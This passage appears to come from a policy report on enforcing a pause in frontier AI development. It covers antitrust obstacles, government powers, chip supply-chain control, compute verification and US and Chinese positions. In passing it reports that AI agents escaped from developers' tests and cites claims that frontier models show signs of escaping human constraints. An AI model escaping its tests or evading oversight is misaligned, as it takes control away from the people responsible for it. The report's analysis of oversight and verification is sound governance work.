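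As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules graded by risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

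The episode shows that experts sometimes restrain themselves even when others could overtake them. The signatories were leaders in the field, and they gave up experiments they wanted to do. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of biology, so a researcher who obeyed it had plenty of other work. Most of the researchers also depended on public money. A scientist who ignored the letter risked losing grants and the respect of colleagues, while an AI company that ignores a similar appeal may gain customers.

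Biologists also had a technical remedy, because they could breed weakened bacteria and test whether they survived outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent that would tell them when it was safe to resume. The commercial race in biotechnology had also barely begun at the time of the moratorium, and discipline slipped once it was under way. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material. The breach was minor, but it is a better guide to AI companies than the moratorium is, because it came from a laboratory competing to develop a valuable product.

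Berg's group had to persuade laboratories all over the world, whereas only a few companies are at the AI frontier. Their small number makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement look more like a cartel.

### Agreements among competitors

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes how AI developers might halt work jointly. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses some of its research. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. All of them resume only after the danger has been analysed, precautions are in place and certain safety thresholds have been met.

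American antitrust law makes such schemes risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay better products could be challenged as one, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

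On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed, and speeches favouring the same policy are weak evidence of one. But a lawsuit can discourage private talks even if it fails. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

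Companies could not safely agree on a pause among themselves, but the law leaves them one safe route, which is to ask Congress together to impose one. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November shows that even willing companies would find the terms difficult. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that their suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

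Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. A company at the limit could use it to make its model much better at programming or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The reply was constructive and came within a week. But if OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet agree on what to measure, they are some way from an agreement that either could check.

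### What governments can already order

A government has more power over a company's competitors than the company does, and sometimes uses it quickly. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's strongest models off the market for about three weeks. How much of a precedent this sets depends on its legal basis. If officials relied on an emergency or national-security power, companies could challenge a long halt in court and a later president could lift it. If they relied mainly on pressure, the episode created no lasting authority. In either case, a company can keep training a model it is not allowed to sell, and can use it in its own research.

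The European Union has a firmer legal basis but a similar gap. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had been able since the 2nd of that month to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear of a large training run before it ends. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month. Such investigations may show how far the Commission's powers extend.

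The American state laws are mainly about disclosure. The Paypers summarised the laws of California, New York and Illinois in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July.

| Law | In force | Main provisions | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluation of models, limits on sale, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Indirect: a developer could lose the European market |
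| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

None of these laws allows officials to order a company to stop training. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, though the reports would give regulators information they'd need for a stricter law.

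The US lacks laws to regulate frontier development more than it lacks the means to enforce them. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could require American companies to pace frontier development today, with little setup time. Their simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, and an auditor would only have to check that the chips were doing that. A looser option would reserve perhaps 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly all of its code and results, and few would give a valuable discovery to their competitors.

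In the most ambitious option from Lifland and colleagues, independent assessors would enforce a cap on risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk a month. That example is less strict than it looks, since 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Lifland and colleagues admit that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. They worked out all of these ideas in about a week and call them tentative.

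AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar argument about agreements between countries. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and let them read internal messages and work logs. This would be very intrusive for the companies but would not require watching the general public, so it partly answers Hodak's fear of a surveillance state. The inspections would not find a secret project outside the known companies.

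Amodei is right that governments legislate slowly, but this is a weaker objection to a simple ban. A government that regulates how companies train models has to keep revising its rules as methods change, while a rule that every chip must be used to serve customers could stay the same for years.

### Who would write the rules

The companies are already helping to write the proposals. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI helped shape the language of the July letter. Amodei has published an outline for federal legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supplied the measure for its proposed limits.

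California's experience suggests that this influence can weaken regulation without preventing it. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a much less demanding bill that Anthropic had endorsed. It mostly requires companies to publish and follow safety policies of a kind that the largest developers already had.

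Amodei's proposals go further than that law. He wants any federal bill to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and a speed limit would bind Anthropic as one of the leading companies. Even so, large firms can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and a halt at today's frontier would protect the companies already there. Under a hardwired pause, chipmakers would have more to lose, because they would have to give up their most advanced training chips for at least ten years. They would probably fight over the definition of "training-capable", and a loose definition could let companies keep training while the pause was formally in force.

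### What is left of the objection

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday can concede that self-regulation will not sustain a long pause. Companies have stopped for weeks at a time, and the law discourages them from agreeing to stop for longer. But a pause does not have to depend on their promises. Contrary to the objection, governments do have workable means of enforcement, at least for companies they can inspect.

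A narrower objection still holds, because a lasting pause needs a legal power over training or chip production, and no American or European law in force lets governments halt training for years. The working group assumes that leaders would prefer to pause, so it does not have to explain why they would create such a power. But the power would also have to outlast the leaders who created it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

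## Chip supply bottlenecks as a means of enforcement

Even a law that outlasted the leaders who passed it would have to be enforced through something physical. Eichengreen and colleagues point to the AI chip supply chain, which has severe bottlenecks. Economists usually use "bottleneck" to mean the stage that limits how much an industry can produce. Officials enforcing a pause would care more about whether a cheat could bypass a stage, whether or not it has spare capacity. A shortage of AI chips therefore doesn't by itself show that governments could control them.

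### From lithography machine to data centre

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The best AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes EUV machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* gives a price of $200 million each, and the newest model costs nearly twice that. ASML sold 44 in 2024, few enough for officials to track every one, and exports need a permit from the Dutch government.

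PauseAI adds that ASML's EUV machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, so in some ways "the Pause button is already built". This overstates the case. The same machines make chips for phones and laptops, so turning them off would stop much of the electronics industry. It also wouldn't affect Chinese factories, because ASML has never sold them one.

Chip factories, or fabs, use these machines to build circuits layer by layer. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for the 3-nanometre process, to which AI chip designers are now moving, according to *AI Chip Components*, a data set from the research group Epoch AI. The finished piece of silicon, the logic die, does the arithmetic but holds little data. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Memory made up about half the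 component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

The last manufacturing stage, advanced packaging, joins the dies and the memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this stage too, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, found no alternative at a comparable scale or yield.

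Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on output. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, points out that expanding them requires new plants that take several years to build. The figures also suggest that inspectors would learn most at CoWoS plants, because almost everything that passes through them is an AI chip. A few extra AI dies would be hard to notice at a fab, which makes advanced dies for many products.

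Nobody has yet had to replace any of these suppliers in a hurry, so the last column of the table gives precedents.

| Stage | Dominant firms | Share | How long comparable projects took |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | All | 13 years from ASML's first research machines (2006) to mass production of chips (2019) |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | Almost all | More than four years from TSMC's announcement of its Arizona fab to volume production |
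| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62, 21 and 17 percent in mid-2025, by Counterpoint Research's estimate | More than a year for Samsung, an established maker, to get one new generation through Nvidia's tests |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Dominant | Several years for a new plant |
| Data centres | Large American cloud and AI companies | Most chips with a known owner | About four months for xAI to equip its first site with 100,000 chips |

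Data centres are the easiest stage of the supply chain to replace, because anyone with enough chips, money and electricity can set one up quickly. Governments would have to control the chips before they reached data centres.

### What China can produce by itself

Every company in the table is based in the United States or in a place that relies on it for defence. American export controls have shut China out of the best foreign chips, and it has been building up its own industry. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, describe China's bet on cheap electricity, domestic AI chips and open models that use compute efficiently. Domestic chips make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, and efficient models reduce the number of chips it needs.

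China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class without EUV by exposing each wafer several times with older machines, which adds cost and defects. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, which designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Even if Huawei meets that target, its output would be only about 3 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and each chip is slower than Nvidia's newest.

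Memory has been another constraint. Huawei said in September 2025 that its 2026 chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

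These dates matter because the hardwired pause is meant to last at least a decade. If a pause began in 2027 and China had its own EUV machines by the early 2030s, foreign control of lithography would end well before the pause did. Even now, that control can keep China's chip output small, but it does not reveal where the chips go. A pause would need inspectors in SMIC's fabs and in Chinese memory and packaging plants, which would require Beijing's consent. The bottlenecks could help persuade Beijing to give it.

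### Registering new chips and finding old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. This requires governments to register new chips, find existing ones and prevent misuse of the registered ones. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to preventing misuse. They think finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

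Registering new chips is the easiest of these jobs. Inspectors would record each chip at the fab and follow it through testing and packaging until a monitored data centre installed it. The agreement would prohibit transfers outside the system by default, and a fab that refused tracking would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough today, since in the worst case governments could halt all production. However, they do not consider law, commerce or sovereignty, or examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The most important fabs are in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China, so even deciding who may send inspectors there would be delicate.

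Governments would start with owners' declarations of their existing chips and compare them with sales records. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

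The AI researcher David Krueger is far more optimistic. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he cites an analysis of the hardwired pause that he wrote with a team of 26 researchers to argue that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. The remaining 0.1 percent would be about 20,000 chips, one-fiftieth of Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure. The estimates may differ partly because they assume access to different information, since a government can demand company records that outside researchers never see.

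The number of missing chips could decide whether a pause works. Two of the eight proposals would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations. Running at the speed of an H100 without interruption or waste, 20,000 chips working together would take about 19 months to reach that limit, while a million would take 12 days. A million missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten use the number only as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

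Governments could also look for the data centres themselves. The table below gives Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis by data centre size, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip). The counts come from a 2023 estimate and include sites with no AI chips.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Signs visible from outside | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
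| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost none | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for a detection threshold near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a single program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that power in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would be of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and factories such as smelters also draw large, steady loads.

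A pause with a low compute ceiling is much harder to enforce than one with a high ceiling. On the same idealised assumptions, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, but only about 28 hours to reach 10^24, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Violations of the narrow halt at today's frontier would therefore be easier to detect in time, though that halt is weaker in other ways.

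### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a model or running one for users (inference). Both consist largely of the same arithmetic, but a large training run requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging updates to the same set of weights, while small groups of chips can handle inference independently. Inspectors can therefore look for signs of training in network traffic and power use, or limit the connections between groups of chips so that large-scale training becomes very slow while inference carries on.

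*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for detecting forbidden training by inspecting a random sample of chips. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, and the developer records the code and data behind each training run. Inspectors pick chips at random, re-run a short stretch of the recorded training and check that it leads to the saved snapshot. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for forbidden training and inspectors sample n chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 1 percent, 300 samples give a 95 percent chance. At 0.1 percent, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. But they can sample only registered chips, so they would not detect a hidden cluster however many samples they took.

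*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method in which the developer or government declares how it has used its large-scale compute, and inspectors check that permitted activities account for all of it. Inspectors do not have to recognise every kind of forbidden training, because any large block of unexplained computing time is a reason to investigate. They could try to account for electricity or algorithms instead, but accounting for compute appears less intrusive.

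Most of the automatic methods are not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms best suited to treaties mostly need more research or are speculative, while those that governments could deploy now have limited use in a treaty. Rivals would also have to trust that the devices could withstand attack by a state. Until they do, Koopmanschap and Barten propose using on-site inspectors with cameras and powering off any hardware whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Powering off hardware is reliable, but it would end the ordinary use of AI that a pause is supposed to allow. A government might accept that for a few weeks in an emergency, but probably not for ten years.

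The hardwired pause avoids much of this, because a chip that runs only approved models cannot train a new one. Each step of training changes the weights, so they no longer match the approved version. Krueger points out that a thief or smuggler could not use such chips to advance the frontier either. This would be a real improvement if the lock held, but the closest precedent, the digital locks on films and music, has a poor record. A new chip usually takes two years or more to design and bring into production, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on inspectors in the meantime.

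### Monitoring research staff and projects

Chip inspections would not reveal a new training method in a researcher's notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, the treaty draft's lead author, lists 28 ways to check on research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could adapt that scheme fairly quickly, and could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

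Inspectors could interview researchers, as they already interview staff at sites covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also lets member states have any site inspected at short notice, with no right of refusal, but none has ever done so. This weakens the precedent, because a power that governments are too cautious to use may not deter cheating.

Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute meaningfully to the research, few enough to monitor. If the research became a crime, he expects total effort to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Those who continued in secret could do a lot with few chips, but they would have trouble confirming their ideas because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher therefore wants inspectors to check the training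 code on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had before the pause. A researcher could develop such a method secretly but would risk discovery when trying to use it in a large monitored data centre.

Enforcement would be weaker if AI could do AI research itself. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

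| Task | Usable now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Register new chips | Factory records and inspections, production halts | Tamper-resistant location reporting |
| Find existing chips | Declarations, sales records, satellite searches for large sites | Reliable detection of small or concealed sites |
| Check how chips are used | Resident inspectors, cameras, powering chips off | Automatic checks that protect trade secrets and withstand a state's attacks |
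| Monitor research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, signed statements by staff | Trustworthy AI review of code, proof of what data a model trained on |

The methods in the middle column mostly need people, access and political permission, while those in the last column would let a pause last for years without inspectors reading everything. IFP recommended in August that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity for verification.

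### Smuggling, dispersed training and better algorithms

Governments have to find smuggled chips that they could otherwise have registered, because those chips lack the sales records that make others traceable. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends that governments require always-on location reporting in the next generation of chips, and that small buyers rent computing time instead of buying hardware. Neither measure would recover chips that smugglers have already moved.

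Old chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, chip faults interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 6 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a hidden stock of chips would take around eleven years to shrink by half.

A cheat might also spread training over many sites, each too small to require monitoring. A thousand clusters of sixteen H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would reach the draft's training limit in about 17 hours if they worked together as efficiently as one machine. But slow connections between sites would waste much of that capacity. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, though they were growing faster. Governments could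 respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each response would extend surveillance to more people who are doing nothing wrong.

Better algorithms could undermine every limit on hardware. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. If a frontier model needs 100,000 chips today, a number that would be difficult to hide, 10,000 would be enough after about two years at the slow end of that range, or seven months at the fast end. Satellite searches begin to fail at clusters of that size. The growth of compute during a pause, the subject of *Agreements Have a Clock*, would add to the danger.

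Restricting research would help far more here than chip controls could. If progress were proportional to effort, and research effort fell by 90 percent, the same tenfold saving would take about 21 years at the slow end and five to six years at the fast end. The proportionality is a guess, and it might not hold if AI systems did the research in secret. Even so, the calculation suggests that a ten-year pause without limits on research would probably fail.

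### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies them by how hard they would be to undo. He considers four reversible, including tampering with hardware monitors and states refusing to accept international verification. He thinks it would be difficult to reverse a loss of control over existing chips or new production, or the spread of training across many sites. Governments could still bring hidden chips under control with enough political will, but he warns that very wide ownership of AI hardware might be effectively permanent.

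Barnett lists five developments that he considers almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model, but anyone who has its weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A pause that began after a catastrophically dangerous model existed would have to control inference as well as training.

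The order makes sense, because governments can seize or disconnect chips but cannot make people forget a method. Barnett's "reversible" label is more doubtful for political problems. A government could change its mind about inspectors in a day, but the delay might allow one of the permanent losses to happen first. His own analysis implies this too, since he lists the development of dangerous models among the possible results of refusing verification.

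### What the bottlenecks establish

Because the supply chain is concentrated, governments can have the control over new chips that the reconstructed argument needs, provided that China admits inspectors to its own factories. Their control over existing chips is weaker. They could probably find the largest sites and many of the owners, but the public evidence does not support much confidence that they could find concealed clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Control of the supply chain gives governments very little power over ideas.

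Barnett, Scher, Koopmanschap, Barten and Krueger all work for organisations that want to restrain AI or warn about its dangers, so their admissions of weakness are more credible than their optimism. The 99.9 percent figure needs an independent check before governments rely on it.

A pause that relied on chips alone would be strongest at the start, when cheats still needed very large clusters. To last ten years, it would have to keep research from weakening the hardware limits. Evidence of cheating would come mainly from employees willing to report their own projects, and a government that made it dangerous to do so would give its rival good reason to doubt everything else it declared.

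## The objection that the US and China fear falling behind

Inspectors can visit data centres, and informants can speak safely, only if governments allow it. The second objection Eichengreen and colleagues consider is that the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind to allow this, or to keep allowing it for years.

Even if neither government is reckless, each may believe that AI will determine which country has the stronger army and the richer economy, and that a short lead could become a lasting one. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, and progress becomes ten times faster once AI systems can do AI research without human help. The leader would gain almost six years' worth of progress, at today's rate, before its rival had such systems. A government that believed this would be reluctant to pause just before building them, and it would know how much its rival could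 gain by cheating.

The fear of falling behind may be mistaken. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, expects being first to matter only in some areas, while AI that goes rogue would be a problem for everyone. Economic history gives this view some support, since German engineers built the first practical petrol cars but American companies came to dominate the industry. But a mistaken fear can still keep a government out of a pause, so evidence of what the two governments believe matters most.

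### Refusing, leaving and cheating

A pause could fail if fear of falling behind led a government to refuse to join, to join and later announce that it was leaving, or to remain a member and train models in secret.

Better inspection overcomes a government's refusal to pause only if the government wants to pause but doubts that its rival would comply. The working group assumes that leaders already want a pause, so it skips the hardest part of the persuasion. Persuading leaders who don't want one requires changing what they believe about the danger or offering them better terms. Irving's conditional halt, in which one party stops first and resumes if nobody follows, is an attempt to persuade them by example.

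Inspectors can't prevent an open withdrawal either, because a country that leaves has nothing to hide. The remedy is to delay how soon that country can resume training. If the chips that could train a frontier model are still in data centres serving users, it can start almost at once. Under the hardwired pause, once governments had retired most of the old chips, a country that left would first have to design and manufacture new ones, which would take two years or more. Its rival could use that time to negotiate or prepare. This advantage is an inference from the design, and Eichengreen and colleagues may defend the pause differently. The pause would also lack this advantage in its early years, while the old chips were still running.

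Verification can at least partly solve the problem of secret cheating. *AI breakout time* suggests designing a pause around how long a cheater would need to make a dangerous advance, much as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Inspectors then wouldn't have to find every violation immediately. If a hidden cluster needed 18 months to pass the frontier, and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding it in each six-month period, it would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection.

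A sceptical commentary, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, asks why any restraint would hold if nobody can verify frontier capability. The answer depends on whether inspectors can find enough of the chips, since they don't need to measure capability directly.

Under the working group's assumption, Eichengreen and colleagues' conclusion is most plausible for secret cheating, and fairly plausible for open withdrawal once governments have retired the old chips. It applies least to refusal to join a pause, which is both governments' current position.

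### What Washington has said and done

President Trump was at first hostile to the September calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump repeated that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also told reporters that the United States was leading and that he wanted it to stay ahead, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in a TechRadar article with the same title as the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

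These remarks contain two arguments. The first, that a slowdown would only benefit China, assumes that China carries on, so a verified joint pause would answer it. The second, "Whoever wins AI, wins", is harder to answer because it treats the lead as valuable in itself. A president who thinks this way would lose something in a joint pause even if China complied fully.

Trump's tone changed over the autumn. In late September he hosted President Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A White House accord on superintelligence recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Amodei. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as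 long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The condition about China in the November remark leaves some room for a joint pause, which would hold both countries back, but no official American statement from these months proposes one. A hotline lets governments warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't require either country to reduce AI training.

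American policy on chips has moved the other way. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to rented chips abroad entirely.

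Congress may go further. As of 3 December, it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Legislators like to attach other measures to that bill because Congress passes it every year. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses from January. This may make little difference to chip controls, because members of both parties favour them.

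A government would impose these controls whether it meant to win the race or wanted something to trade away in negotiations, so the controls alone don't show which aim the American government has.

One episode suggests that Washington is sometimes willing to hold back its own companies. In June, the government acted through the Commerce Department to take Anthropic's strongest models off the market, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the company said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials, so the gain in security was open to dispute. The government still put a leading American company at a disadvantage for a few weeks, though it did not stop Anthropic from training models.

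### What Beijing has said and done

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the September proposals within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests". The ministry also said the proposals came from a Cold War playbook.

The ministry was responding to a plan that put China at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Since his plan left coordination with authoritarian governments until last, a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a proposal that China stay in second place. The ministry's reply is therefore little evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries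 equally.

Two months later, Chinese authorities were showing more concern about safety. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng, a Chinese news site. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a November LessWrong post.

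The planning agency's statement is policy, but a plan to legislate faster is not a law. Neither the statement nor the essay commits China to a pause. Officials learn from an essay in a Party journal what they may safely say. This matters because few people in China's system would propose a joint halt while the leadership treated the subject as an American trick.

China also has the agencies and rules to restrain its own companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules over four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules mainly concerned how AI creates and spreads information online. The officials who check what chatbots tell the public have not had to check what companies train in data centres, but they already know those companies and can order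 them to hand over a model.

Outside commentators are more hopeful than the Foreign Ministry's language suggests. Scott Singer of Carnegie thinks Beijing's reaction probably reflected the state of relations with Washington, especially fierce opposition to any attempt to contain China's economy, rather than a permanent stance. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he says Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), made a similar observation in July, before the Qiushi essay appeared. In the June commentary from Fudan University, academics who do not speak for the government interpret Anthropic's proposal as implying that a pause would be viable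 only if both countries took part.

A different argument holds that China isn't competing with the US in the way Washington imagines. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing began in 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the story built on that plan may misrepresent China's aims. China's later plans emphasize using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A government with that priority would lose less from a pause than its rivals suppose, because people could keep using existing models. Still, Chinese companies have rented foreign chips to train better models, so they evidently care about the frontier as well.

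### How far ahead America is

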